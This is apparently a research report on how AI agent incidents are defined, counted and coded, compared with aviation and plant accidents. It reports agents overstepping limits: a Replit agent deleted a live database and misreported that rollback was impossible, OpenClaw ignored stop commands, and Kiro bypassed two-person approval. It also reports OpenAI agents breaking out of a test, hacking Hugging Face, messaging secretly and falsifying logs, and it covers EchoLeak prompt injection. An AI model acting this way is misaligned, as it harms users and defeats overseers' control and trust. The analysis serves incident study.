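"No timely intervention" means that a failure is visible but leaves no real chance to stop it. In the clearest case, PocketOS, an agent doing routine work in a test environment used an access token that the company had issued for managing web domains. The token also allowed the agent to delete live data. Nobody could have noticed and reacted in the nine seconds the deletion took, so the useful safeguard would have been a token with narrower permissions.

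In an "intervention or handoff failure", someone reacts in time, but the attempt doesn't work. For example, a director of alignment at Meta saw an agent called OpenClaw start deleting her email. She sent it repeated stop commands from her phone, but it kept going and had permanently deleted more than 200 emails by the time she reached her computer and ended the program.

"No effective repair" covers what happens after a failure. A user asked Google's Antigravity agent to clear one project's temporary files, but it deleted an entire drive partition with a command that bypasses the recycle bin. Attempts to recover the files largely failed.

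These distinctions are useful because each suggests a different remedy: enforceable limits for Replit, narrower permissions for PocketOS, a working stop button for OpenClaw, and recoverable deletion for Antigravity. All four accidents would probably get the same three codes in the MIT causal taxonomy.

Other modes concern what people understand about the agent. An example of "unclear agent role" is a support bot that signed itself "Sam" and told customers of the coding tool Cursor about a nonexistent company policy. "Unclear provenance" means people cannot tell where information came from or whether anyone checked it, as when ChatGPT invented articles and attributed them to real *Guardian* journalists.

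"Overextension of delegated authority" covers cases in which permission lasts longer or extends further than its purpose requires. Amazon assigned its Kiro agent to fix a bug, and the agent inherited an engineer's elevated access, allowing it to bypass a rule that two people must approve changes to live systems. It deleted and rebuilt the environment, and an Amazon cloud service in mainland China was down for about 13 hours.

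### What changes with autonomy

Wang and colleagues found all 12 modes at both levels of autonomy, and concluded that greater autonomy changes the form of a failure more often than its category. At low autonomy, for example, a failed intervention might be a companion chatbot that keeps making sexual advances after its user objects. At high autonomy, it might be an agent that keeps deleting email after its user objects, which, unlike the chatbot's advances, leaves something to restore.

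Some researchers argue that the way a company sets up an agent matters as much as the model. If OpenAI's Operator had only been able to report results, for example, the same model would have returned a list of cheap eggs instead of buying them. Adding an approval step does not guarantee that an agent is safe, because the agent may skip the step, the designers may leave it out for the one operation that matters, or the person may approve everything without looking.

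The claim about all 12 modes is weaker than it sounds because it requires only one incident of each mode at each level, and two of the table's 24 cells hold five or six incidents. The researchers acknowledge that they derived the categories mostly from low-autonomy incidents, so a set dominated by autonomous agents might have produced different categories. The incidents also span 2016 to 2026, with high autonomy concentrated in the later years, so some apparent effects of autonomy may be differences between older and newer products.

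A few of the low-autonomy examples are also hard to reconcile with the definition. Apple's software sent a notification that a darts player had won a championship whose final had not yet been played, and an Amazon Alexa in Germany began playing loud music at 2 am while its owner was out. Neither case involved a person at each step. The two coders agreed almost perfectly on autonomy, with a kappa of 0.95, but their agreement doesn't mean the labels fit the definition.

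The counts reflect only failures that became public, and those that a company catches internally rarely reach either database. Boundary violation has the most incidents, 261, perhaps because an agent that does something nobody asked for is newsworthy. Of the 60 cases of "no timely intervention", 54 involved high autonomy, as one would expect if agents act faster than people can. This is the most suggestive figure, but Wang and colleagues decline to draw a conclusion from it.

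They list five details that incident databases should add, none of which either repository records: the agent's level of autonomy, how many actions separated the last human input from the harm, whether there was a checkpoint, whether anyone could undo the result, and who bore the harm. For Replit, public reports cover all but the number of actions, which is unknown because Lemkin did not publish the full sequence of prompts. The agent was working with high autonomy, no checkpoint stopped it, Lemkin could undo the deletion, and he and his project bore the harm.

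### Looking inside the agent

The 12 modes describe what people could and couldn't do, but not why the agent acted as it did. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) offers a framework for explaining this. Following methods such as HFACS, it treats an accident as having a chain of causes, which it sorts into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors.

System factors stay the same wherever people use the agent. They include its training data, training methods, standing instructions and scaffolding, the code that connects a model to its tools. Contextual factors depend on the situation and include a vague task, unreliable information and access to more tools than the task needs. Cognitive errors are observable flaws in how the agent takes in information, understands it, makes decisions or carries out actions. Ezell and colleagues stress that the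 term does not imply a human-like mind.

The framework suggests several hypotheses about the Replit incident. The scaffolding may have been unable to block destructive commands during a freeze, which would be a system factor. The agent had access to the live database and lacked the rollback documentation, both contextual factors. The agent put another goal ahead of the freeze, which was an error of decision-making, and its claim about rollback was an error of understanding.

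Incident databases lack the records needed to test these hypotheses: the agent's inputs, outputs and written reasoning, documentation of the system and its recent changes, and details of each tool. The agent's explanation that it had "panicked" is poor evidence because it came after the action. Ezell and colleagues warn that even the reasoning a model writes out before acting may not reflect how it reached the action.

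Ezell and colleagues give the example of EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that outside researchers found and Microsoft fixed. An attacker could hide instructions in an email that made Copilot reveal confidential information without the user doing anything. Public accounts show that Copilot's filters missed the instructions, but not whether the model misidentified them as a legitimate request or identified them as suspicious and followed them anyway. Only internal logs could settle that, and companies may not keep them. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic stored business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and some customers had agreements under which it stored nothing.

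The framework effectively puts the AI agent where HFACS puts the pilot. That suits an accident in which the agent took the action, but it covers little of the person's role. Users appear mainly as the source of unclear or conflicting instructions, and no factor covers someone who trusted the agent too much. Ezell and colleagues also report no results from coders applying their categories, so how consistently people would use them is unknown.

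### Finding the weak points in advance

Larwood and colleagues, who invented the air-traffic tool mentioned earlier, also proposed a method for designers. The designers first draw the person's work and the machine's work side by side as two repeating loops of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. They then mark every point where information passes between the loops and ask how each exchange could go wrong.

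The designers ask whether people will use the machine's output as intended, or will misuse, abuse or ignore it. They also examine the output itself: how often it is acceptable, whether its errors follow a pattern, whether it varies when the input stays the same, whether small changes in the input alter it greatly, how it conveys uncertainty, and how it performs at the edge of its intended conditions. Finally, they trace each failure to its causes and effects.

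In the air-traffic example, the failures include a recommended landing sequence that keeps changing and one that takes the controller too long to understand. Working backwards, an analyst could trace the second failure to data at the edge of what the tool can handle, or to a tool that reacts too strongly to small changes. The scenario was inspired by a real incident in December 2023, when a busy controller missed an opportunity to bring in an aircraft sooner after it had declared a fuel emergency. The example illustrates the method but does not test it.

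Replit's designers could have used the method before launch. The agent's statement that rollback would not work is a point where information passes from machine to person. Asking what a user would do if such a statement were false leads to a safeguard, such as a restore button that does not depend on the agent's advice.

An investigator of the same deletion would need different evidence for each of the three approaches. Applying Wang and colleagues' modes requires an account of what Lemkin could see, stop and reverse, which press reports largely supply. Ezell and colleagues' framework requires Replit's logs and system documents. Larwood and colleagues' method needs a diagram of the product and a list of the exchanges that its designers failed to protect. An incident database could adopt Wang and colleagues' modes with the information it already collects, but would need the developer's cooperation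 to use the other two approaches.

### Which modes apply to pilots and plant operators

Many of Wang and colleagues' 12 modes have recognisable counterparts in the accidents already described, even though the researchers had ordinary users in mind, not trained operators of fixed-function machines.

| Failure mode | Counterpart with conventional automation |
|---|---|
| Limited visibility | Close. Buncefield's supervisors could fully view only one tank at a time. |
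| Insufficient control | Close. Cutting power to Flight 302's stabiliser stopped MCAS but also the pilots' electric control of it. |
| Failure goes undetected | Close. Asiana 214's crew did not notice that the autothrottle had stopped holding speed. |
| No timely intervention | Close. Uber's operator in Tempe looked up about a second before impact. |
| Intervention or handoff failure | Close. Flight 302's crew stopped MCAS but could not turn the manual wheel. |
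| Unclear provenance | Partial. Buncefield's alarms and display depended on the same gauge. |
| Overextension of delegated authority | Partial. Plants also have permissions that people can stretch, but a gauge cannot inherit them. |
| Unhealthy dependency | Partial. Over-reliance has a counterpart, and emotional attachment does not. |
| No effective repair | Too broad. It fits almost any explosion or crash. |
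| Unclear agent role | Weak. Pilots know that the autopilot is a machine. |
| Boundary violation | Weak. It needs a request that the system can interpret too freely. |
| Accumulated behavioural drift | Weak. It needs a system that adapts to its users. |

The five close matches concern whether people can see a failure and act on it. They would be the best starting point for comparing AI agents with older automation, and four of the five had a kappa of at least 0.85. But the coders classified only AI incidents, so someone would still have to test whether the definitions work on NTSB or CSB reports.

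The category "no effective repair" would need a new definition for process-plant accidents. It distinguishes well between software accidents because people can often restore deleted data. Nobody can reverse an explosion, so the category would apply to nearly every process-plant accident.

The weak matches depend more on the kind of system than on the kind of user. The Meta director whose email disappeared was an AI specialist, and Amazon's Kiro was working for professional engineers. Their training did not protect them, because an agent with an open-ended task can do things that nobody listed in advance. If a chemical plant gave its operators such an agent, boundary violations and overextended authority could occur there too, however well the operators knew the plant.

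The 12 modes leave out things that older domains need to record. Disuse, in which people ignore automation that would have helped them, is missing because the researchers included only incidents in which an agent caused a failure or harm. The modes also omit fatigue, training and managers' decisions, which HFACS covers in detail.

Over-reliance only partly fits the dependency mode. That mode, which includes the driver in the 2016 Tesla crash, develops through repeated use, but people can also trust a machine too much on a single occasion. Lemkin believed the agent when it said that rollback would not work, and he later told Nolan that he would now challenge such a claim. His mistake did not require months of habit, and "no effective repair" doesn't fit either, because he could repair the damage. A taxonomy meant for both AI agents and conventional automation would need a separate category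 for over-reliance, however quickly it develops.

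## Which events are recorded and how they are counted

Even if aviation authorities, plant regulators and AI databases adopted one definition of over-reliance, their figures would not be comparable, because they have different criteria for which events to record. A refinery that uses API's tiers reports a large petrol leak even if it injures nobody, while a near miss in a small aircraft need not be reported to ICAO. The same misplaced trust in a faulty display could therefore be recorded in one domain and not in the other. AI records vary even more, because the organisations that keep them disagree about what an incident is.

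### Definitions of an AI incident

The AI Incident Database has broader inclusion criteria than most. According to Sidhu and colleagues, it records any "alleged harm or near harm" to people, property or the environment that involves an AI system. Because the harm need only be alleged, editors can add an entry before anyone has established what happened. AIAAIC also accepts events that could have caused harm, but only if they have become public, so its definition of an incident excludes failures that companies keep quiet.

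The OECD's definition covers events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four kinds of harm: injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or of certain legal protections, and harm to property, communities or the environment. It excludes near misses. The words "use" and "indirectly" make it broad enough to include harm that results when a driver trusts a working system too much.

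The EU's AI Act has a narrower category, the "serious incident". It covers deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, breaches of EU law protecting fundamental rights, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A long power cut might not qualify if engineers eventually restored the supply. Article 73 requires infrastructure cases to be reported within two days, deaths within ten and the rest within 15. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must separately report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay".

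California's SB 53 applies only to frontier models, the most advanced ones, and defines four kinds of "critical safety incident". The first is unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or their alteration or theft, if death or injury results. The second is a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. The third is harm that results when a "catastrophic risk" materialises. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Only the fourth kind can apply before anyone is harmed. Developers have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

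New York's RAISE Act adopts California's definition. An earlier version of the act tied incidents to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, note that the New York law and a similar one in Illinois take effect at the start of 2027 and shorten the deadline to 72 hours.

An incident database can contain entries that do not fit its written definition. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure*, object to several AIAAIC entries, including one about smog from gas turbines at a data centre owned by the AI company xAI. The turbines powered AI, but the smog was not caused by an AI system failing. A count of AIAAIC's entries therefore includes some events that are not AI failures.

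### The Hugging Face breach

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents taking an internal cybersecurity test broke out of their test environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models, in effect to steal the answers to the test. According to Mission Local, the agents exploited a software flaw to reach the internet, left one another secret messages on a message board and falsified parts of their own activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board, and 700 joined the attack.

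California's Office of Emergency Services receives the reports that SB 53 requires. Jonathan Snow, one of its deputy directors, said at a hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold". The public learned the details from OpenAI and from outside investigators whom the company had given access.

Most of the definition did not apply, because the hack killed and injured nobody. It is less clear whether the part about deception applied. Falsifying logs looks like an attempt to get around the developer's monitoring. The exception for tests covers only those designed to provoke that behaviour, and OpenAI was testing whether its agents could hack, not whether they would hide what they had done. So the exception arguably does not apply, and the case depends on whether the deception showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An official could reasonably decide that it did not,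 because the agents were stealing test answers, or that it did, because 700 of them broke into a company together. The office gave only a general explanation, that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

Legislators had also narrowed the law on purpose. A California Assembly committee analysis lists an amendment that limited certain categories of critical safety incident to those that result in actual harm. The law did not cover the hack. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company, which once opposed the law, has since asked the state to strengthen it. In November California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the hack and the company's safeguards, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026).

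*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, points out that OpenAI notified the EU authorities of the breach. The notification does not prove that the breach was a "serious incident". Fischer and Presta consider it unclear whether OpenAI had to report at all, because the breach did not obviously cause any of the listed harms. European Commission guidance includes cybersecurity breaches among serious incidents, but it is not binding. The AI Office nevertheless judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient.

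The same agents and servers led to one official report in Europe and none in California, so a researcher who counted reports might wrongly conclude that frontier AI was causing more trouble in Europe.

### What the US government asked for in October 2026

Federal officials acted after Anthropic disclosed that its models had misused government systems. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes one case, in which a model had to fill in a practice copy of a visa application. The practice form failed to load, so the model found the real one on a State Department website and used it to submit 20 incomplete applications in May and August. The department processed none of them.

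On 9 October the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a new task force on advanced AI, told all AI companies that they must "immediately disclose" incidents involving their models. The task force called the process "not optional" in a statement printed by Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. The statement did not make clear how the government would enforce this or what penalty a company would face if it did not report. Days later, the task force put Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, in charge of designing a way for companies to report.

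The federal government published its definition separately, on 16 October, in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), a set of ten voluntary practices from its agencies for technical standards (NIST), signals intelligence (NSA) and cybersecurity (CISA). The document defines a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits or oversight its operator imposed. The incident does not have to affect anyone outside the company. A "near-miss" is an event that stopped short of this but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of it.

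The Hugging Face breach and the visa applications fit this definition well. EchoLeak, the Copilot flaw that let attackers hide instructions in an email, does not fit, because the agencies count instructions even when they come from an attacker. The San Antonio crash does not fit either, because the Ford's automation did only what its driver had asked for. The table applies the wording of each definition to three events, regardless of which country's law would govern them.

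| Definition | Hugging Face breach | San Antonio crash | Visa applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Yes | Yes | Perhaps, as near harm |
| OECD | Probably, as harm to property | Yes, a death | Doubtful |
| EU serious incident | Disputed | Yes, a death | Doubtful |
| California and New York | No, according to California | No, not a frontier model | No |
| Federal control incident | Yes | No | Yes |

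No two columns match. The San Antonio column matters most for comparing AI with older automation, because over-reliance usually involves a machine working as its designers intended. If the federal definition became the standard for AI records, they would include almost no cases of over-reliance, however common it was.

### How the source shapes the record

A Boeing 777 crew could make the same mistake as the crew of Asiana 214 and still land normally. The autothrottle would go into HOLD and the speed would begin to fall, but one of the pilots would notice at 1,000 feet and add power. Almost no record would show the event, even though it would include everything of interest to someone studying mode confusion.

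The NTSB would probably not investigate, since formal investigations concentrate on accidents and the most serious incidents. These investigations provide the best evidence about causes, including management and design, but they cover very few events. Journalists would not hear about the flight. Whether anyone filed a mandatory report would depend on the list of reportable events and on someone at the airline treating the loss of speed as one of them.

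Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics can report events to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). NASA removes names and other identifying details before adding a report to a public database. The FAA pays for the system but does not learn who filed a report. It also generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it to NASA within ten days, but these protections do not cover accidents or crimes.

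This arrangement produces candid accounts of how people lose track of automation, but it is a poor guide to how often they do, because filing is voluntary and pilots gain most from it when they may have broken a rule. If the number of reports about mode confusion doubled, pilots might be getting confused more often, or an airline might have reminded its crews to file. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for collecting near misses involving AI.

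Mandatory reports are limited in a different way, because a company can report only what it notices. In July 2026, one of Anthropic's models sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October, so an August count of July's incidents would have missed it. Automated monitoring helps, but Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than monitors reported 38.3% of incidents.

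Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, often cannot observe what other people's copies do, as Matias and Zhang (2026) point out in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*. A law that relies on developers' reports could therefore make these models look safer than closed ones only because their failures go unobserved. Matias and Zhang would extend reporting to companies further down the supply chain that deploy the models.

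AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database rely mostly on press coverage, which depends on what reporters find out and consider worth a story. For example, Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and Google told the public nearly two months later, when the *Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. Both databases might still have no entry for the incident if nobody had asked.

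### Six shared incidents out of thirty

Wang and colleagues compared 20 incidents from AIAAIC with 16 from the AI Incident Database, all with "agent" in their titles. Only six appeared in both repositories, a fifth of the 30 distinct incidents.

The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many incidents are missing from both repositories. AIAAIC had six of the 16 incidents in the AI Incident Database, or 37.5%. If it includes the same proportion of all agent incidents, its 20 entries imply a total of 20 ÷ 0.375, or about 53, of which 23 are in neither repository. Biologists use this calculation to estimate fish populations from two catches. It assumes that the two samples are independent, which is doubtful here because both repositories draw on the press, and a famous failure is likely to appear in both. The true total would then be higher. However, the repositories may give the same incident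 different titles, only one of which contains "agent", and this would make the overlap look too small and the estimate too high.

The wider search also found little overlap between the repositories. It produced 979 records and only 29 duplicates, so about 3% of the distinct incidents appeared in both. The search relied partly on product names taken from AIAAIC, which may have reduced the overlap. Even so, two researchers who counted AI agent failures in different repositories would be counting mostly different events.

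### One fault or thousands of events

The Hugging Face breach could be counted as one event, because there was one victim, or as 700, because 700 agents took part. Its dates are also unclear. Outside investigators from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research looked at 18 days beginning on 26 June, but OpenAI acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity in May. Someone could count the May activity as an early part of the same incident, a separate incident or a near miss.

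Sidhu and colleagues list as unresolved where one AI incident ends and the next begins, and how to count a fault that recurs across many deployments. The visa case could be counted as one incident, two (May and August) or 20, and Gemini's test run as one or three.

Older domains have a milder form of the same problem. In aviation records, the crashes of Lion Air Flight 610 in 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 are two accidents, although the same software design, MCAS, contributed to both. This works because each crash is a separate event and investigators can examine every one. A language model that tends to invent sources may do so thousands of times a day for unconnected users, but the databases usually record only the one case that a newspaper covered.

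Both ways of counting are valid because they answer different questions. An engineer deciding what to fix wants the number of distinct faults. A passenger or an insurer wants to know how often harm occurs, so a fault that causes harm a thousand times must count a thousand times. A record can support both counts if each harm or near miss has its own entry and entries from the same fault share an identifier. This is impractical for minor errors that occur thousands of times, so the company would have to supply an estimated total.

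Articles are a poor unit for counting failures, because the number written about a failure mostly measures how much it interested the press. Agarwal and Nene found that in September 2024 the AI Incident Database had 759 incidents and more than 3,500 reports about them, an average of over four reports per incident.

### Share and rate

Suppose two domains record events in the same way, and coders sort them into the same categories without a single disagreement.

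| | Domain A | Domain B |
|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance events | 10 | 10 |
| All recorded events | 50 | 25 |
| Hours of operation | 1 million | 5 million |
| Over-reliance as a share of events | 20% | 40% |
| Over-reliance events per million hours | 10 | 2 |

Over-reliance accounts for twice as large a share of events in domain B as in domain A, but in A it occurs five times as often per hour of work. Someone who saw only the shares would send the over-reliance experts to B, the domain with the lower rate.

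The two measures are connected by the total number of events:

rate = share × (all events ÷ hours)

The rate of over-reliance failures is 0.2 × 50 = 10 per million hours in domain A and 0.4 × 5 = 2 in domain B. Over-reliance makes up a larger share of failures in B because B has few other failures, three per million hours against A's 40. If an industry fixed its maintenance problems and did nothing about over-reliance, the share of failures due to over-reliance would rise.

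With only ten events each, either count could be high or low by chance. A 95% interval for a count of ten runs from about 5 to 18, which gives rates of 5 to 18 per million hours for A and 1 to 4 for B. The intervals do not overlap, so the difference in rates in this example is probably real.

The comparison between A and B would not be valid if they defined events differently. Suppose that A records near misses as well as harmful events, that nine of its ten over-reliance events were near misses, and that B records only events that caused harm. Counting only harmful events, A has one per million hours and B has two, which reverses the ranking.

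The rate also depends on which hours are counted. People can over-rely on automation only while it is switched on. If A used its automation for a tenth of the time, its ten events happened in 100,000 hours, a rate of 100 per million automated hours. This is why the NTSB wanted carmakers to report miles driven with driver assistance on, as well as total miles.

In Wen and colleagues' comparison of sixty accidents, over-reliance accounts for a larger share of the vehicle cases than of the plant cases. Because the comparison gives only shares, the rate of over-reliance could be higher in vehicles than in plants, lower or the same.

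The AI databases also don't record exposure, meaning how much people use the systems. The AI Incident Database grew from 759 incidents in September 2024 to 1,505 in June 2026. AI systems might have become more dangerous over those 21 months, people might have used them far more, or reporters and editors might have paid closer attention. If use more than doubled while coverage stayed the same, the rate of incidents per use fell.

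The right unit is not obvious. Hours suit a pilot or a plant operator, but 700 agents working at once produce 700 agent-hours in an hour, possibly with nobody supervising. The number of users is a poor guide to how much each of them delegated. Completed tasks would be a better measure, although a task can take seconds or days. For over-reliance, the best measure may be the number of times a person had to decide whether to accept the system's output, since those are the times when someone could trust it too much. This measure would also apply to cockpits and control rooms better than tasks would.

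### What a common record would contain

The OECD published a reporting framework in 2025 with 29 criteria, intended for use across countries and industries. As Sidhu and colleagues describe it, the framework covers how people were using the system, how autonomous it was and whether several systems interacted. Reporters state whether the AI was a direct cause or a contributing factor, and can also choose more specific causes, including human error, intentional misuse and over-reliance. The over-reliance category makes the framework unusually helpful for comparing AI with older automation, since API's causal factors, eMARS and HFACS have no equivalent.

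Agarwal and Nene drew up a schema of 30 fields for AI incidents. Four hold submission details that the public does not see, and they checked the other 26 against the two main repositories. Only five existed in both: the identifier, the title, the date, and the names of the developer and the deployer. Six existed in neither, including the incident's severity, its cause and the version of the AI system. They compared only the basic fields of each repository, not the taxonomies that researchers have added, so actual coverage is a little better. For instance, AIAAIC's separate harm taxonomy covers psychological harm and human rights, which Agarwal and Nene marked as missing.

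The schema improves the description of each incident but does not solve the counting problem, because it does not link repeated occurrences of one fault and has no field for the amount of use. The accompanying taxonomy, for telecoms and energy networks, has four causes of failure. The nearest to over-reliance is "human-related AI errors", which groups design flaws with oversight errors.

A record meant for comparisons between domains could take most of what it needs from existing proposals.

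| Field | Who already asks for it | Why a comparison needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Agarwal and Nene | To set deaths beside deaths and near misses beside near misses |
| Over-reliance as a possible cause | OECD | To find failures of interaction |
| Autonomy and context of use | OECD | To separate agents from advisory tools |
| System version | Agarwal and Nene; European Commission | To recognise one fault in several events |
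| Dates of start, end and detection | European Commission | To allow for late discovery |
| Identifier for a shared fault | Not in Agarwal and Nene's schema | To count faults as well as events |

The European Commission's entries come from its draft templates for reports under the AI Act. The templates do not define the "end date", which could be the day the company fixed the system or the day the harm stopped. Under the templates, a company gives only a likely cause at first and the root cause in a final report. This seems sensible, because a company that has to choose a cause within days will often guess. A database that never collects the final report will keep that guess.

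Exposure is not in the table because it does not belong in an incident record. It covers all the flights, shifts and tasks in which nothing went wrong, so someone has to collect that data separately.

### Why companies hold back

A candid report explains what failed, which safeguards fell short and what the engineers knew at the time. Hoefer observes that the same information would help a plaintiff or a prosecutor. OpenAI published an account of the Hugging Face breach that the law did not require, and California sued the company less than three months after the outside investigators reported. The lawsuit may well be justified, but it gives other companies a reason to disclose as little as possible about their own failures.

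The investigators from METR and Redwood agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or how it had responded. Their account therefore describes the agents' behaviour in detail but contains almost nothing about management. A coder would have little information for the supervisory and organisational tiers of HFACS, and might wrongly record that the organisation had played no part.

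GovAI recommends testing a "safe harbor", some legal protection for companies that report early and candidly. It also wants reporting to be mandatory for near misses and for incidents during training, testing and internal use. ASRS suggests that such protection can work, but it covers individual pilots for minor, unintentional violations, rather than companies with valuable products to protect. According to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, the Super Intelligence Force has urged agencies to limit the liability of companies that report critical incidents, though an item on a software vendor's website is weak evidence of a policy change. Matias and Zhang think that the RAISE Act gives some organisations a reason to avoid reporting, and they suggest making reports easier to file and setting strong rules on conflicts of interest.

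Confidentiality encourages reporting but makes research harder. California exempts certain reports under SB 53 from its public-records law, according to LexBlog, and eMARS withholds the names of industrial sites. If outsiders cannot read the reports, they cannot recode them into another domain's categories or check the labels. Publishing only the coded fields would be a compromise, but readers would have to trust whoever did the coding. ASRS publishes the narratives with the names removed. That would be harder for AI, where a description of the model and the task often identifies the company. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists information sharing among the areas where the agency plans more work.

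Usage data should be easier to obtain than candid reports. AI companies meter the use of their systems to charge for it, and they could report a monthly total of tasks or agent-hours without admitting any failure. They might resist because the total could reveal how well a product was selling. A regulator could collect the totals in confidence and publish only the rates, much as process-safety bodies publish events per 200,000 working hours without disclosing each company's hours.

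## Whether different people assign the same category

A count of over-reliance also depends on who reads the reports. An aviation authority and a plant regulator could record the same kinds of event, measure exposure in the same way and share one definition, yet report different figures for similar accidents if the aviation coder labels as over-reliance what the plant coder would label as a bad gauge. To find out how much this matters, researchers have two or more coders label the same reports independently and then compare the labels.

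### Agreement beyond chance

Percent agreement is the share of reports on which two coders made the same decision. It is easy to understand, but it can be high even if the coders choose at random. If each of them marked a random 5% of reports as mode confusion, they would agree on about 90% of reports, because both would leave most reports unmarked.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

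Expected agreement is how often the coders would agree by chance if each used the category as often as they actually did. In the table, two coders read 100 reports and decide whether each of two categories applies.

| | Rare category | Common category |
|---|---|---|
| Both say yes | 2 | 45 |
| Both say no | 88 | 45 |
| Only the first says yes | 5 | 5 |
| Only the second says yes | 5 | 5 |
| Observed agreement | 90% | 90% |
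| Expected agreement | 87% | 50% |
| Kappa | 0.23 | 0.80 |

For the rare category, each coder says yes to 7 reports in 100. By chance, both would say yes 0.07 × 0.07 = 0.5% of the time and no 0.93 × 0.93 = 86.5% of the time, so they would agree 87% of the time. Their observed agreement is 90%, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.87) ÷ (1 − 0.87), or 0.23. The low figure is fair because the coders agreed on only two of the 12 reports that at least one of them marked.

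*When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) sorted the ways organisations respond to AI incidents into 32 categories, and two people independently coded 300 records. For "conflict of interest protections", they agreed on 97.0% of the records, but kappa was only 0.17. One person used the label three times and the other eight times, and they chose the same record only once. For "incident response and recovery", they agreed on 96.0%, but kappa was 0.86 because both people applied the label to the same 47 records.

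Many studies use a related measure, Krippendorff's alpha, which can handle more than two coders and missing labels. By convention, an alpha above 0.80 supports firm conclusions, and one between 0.67 and 0.80 supports tentative ones. On a common scale for kappa, 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" and anything higher is "almost perfect". These cut-offs are rules of thumb, and a figure good enough for spotting a broad trend may be too low for comparing two industries.

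Kappa is also hard to compare between domains because it depends on how common the category is. Suppose two coders each find 90% of the true cases of over-reliance and wrongly mark 5% of the other reports, and their mistakes are independent. If 30% of the reports really involve over-reliance, their kappa will be about 0.72. If only 3% do, it will be about 0.30, even though the coders are just as accurate. When a study publishes the four counts behind each kappa, as Popchanovska and colleagues did, readers can judge whether the category was common or rare.

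### How well HFACS coders agree

Researchers have tested HFACS, the four-tier scheme for human error, more often than most accident taxonomies. In the largest test described here, *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)*, Ergai, Cohen and colleagues (2016) recruited 125 safety professionals from two-day HFACS training workshops. The participants coded 95 causal factors from real industrial accidents, five for each of the 19 categories, straight after training and again two weeks later. Ergai and colleagues judged the scheme reliable, and participants agreed with their own earlier choices slightly more than with one another's.

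However, agreement fell below the minimum acceptable level for five categories: skill-based error, decision error, inadequate supervision, planned inappropriate operations and supervisory violation. The first four are among the categories that made Asiana 214 hard to code. The pilot's mistake with the autothrottle could be either a skill-based error or a decision error, and the boundary between those two is one of the less reliable in the scheme.

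The test was also easier than ordinary coding in some ways. The participants had just finished a workshop, and somebody had already picked out the causes for them. A coder who starts with a whole accident report must first decide what counts as a cause, and two coders may disagree about that too. Every category in the test also had five examples, so none was rare.

Olsen (2011), in *Coding ATC incident data using HFACS*, ran a test closer to everyday work. Military air traffic controllers and human-factors specialists trained themselves with a workbook, read 14 incident reports and coded the findings. Consensus on the categories was similarly low in both groups, so general knowledge of human factors did not solve the problem. Olsen concluded that HFACS coding may be unreliable in small organisations, which are unlikely to have a large team of practised coders.

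Agreement can also be lower after training ends. Cotter and Yesilbas (2018), in *An Attribute Agreement Method for HFACS Inter-Rater Reliability Assessment*, had three instructor pilots code 347 US Air Force accident reports with the US Defense Department's version of HFACS. In the last round of training, the pilots agreed with one another 72% of the time. When the researchers later checked a random sample of the finished work, agreement was 53%. The technique normally counts a match only if all the raters agree, which is a stricter test than comparing two people. But the figures are raw percentages, so they include some agreement by chance.

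### The dispute over the 2015 review

Cohen, Wiegmann and Shappell (2015), in *Evaluating the reliability of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, reviewed 14 papers and found that most reported acceptable agreement. Reported agreement was higher when coders had more training and when researchers made fewer changes to the framework. Wiegmann and Shappell had created HFACS.

Burnham (2017), of the Air Force Safety Center, objected in a letter to the journal that the review misrepresented three of the papers. All three had tested the Defense Department's version, which adds about 150 detailed "nanocodes" below the main categories. They reported acceptable overall agreement but attributed it to coders rejecting nanocodes that obviously did not apply. Agreement on the causes themselves was not acceptable.

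A made-up example shows how large the effect can be. Two coders each choose five of 147 nanocodes for an accident, and only two of their choices match. They agree on those two and on the 139 codes that neither chose, so their raw agreement is 141 ÷ 147, or 96%, even though three of each coder's five choices differ from the other's. Kappa is 0.38.

Burnham also pointed out that eight of the 14 papers had not set out to test reliability. By his count, five of the other six found HFACS unreliable, and the sixth found it reliable but used only two coders. He added that the Air Force had stopped coding its less serious ground accidents in October 2015 because the Defense Department's version was unreliable.

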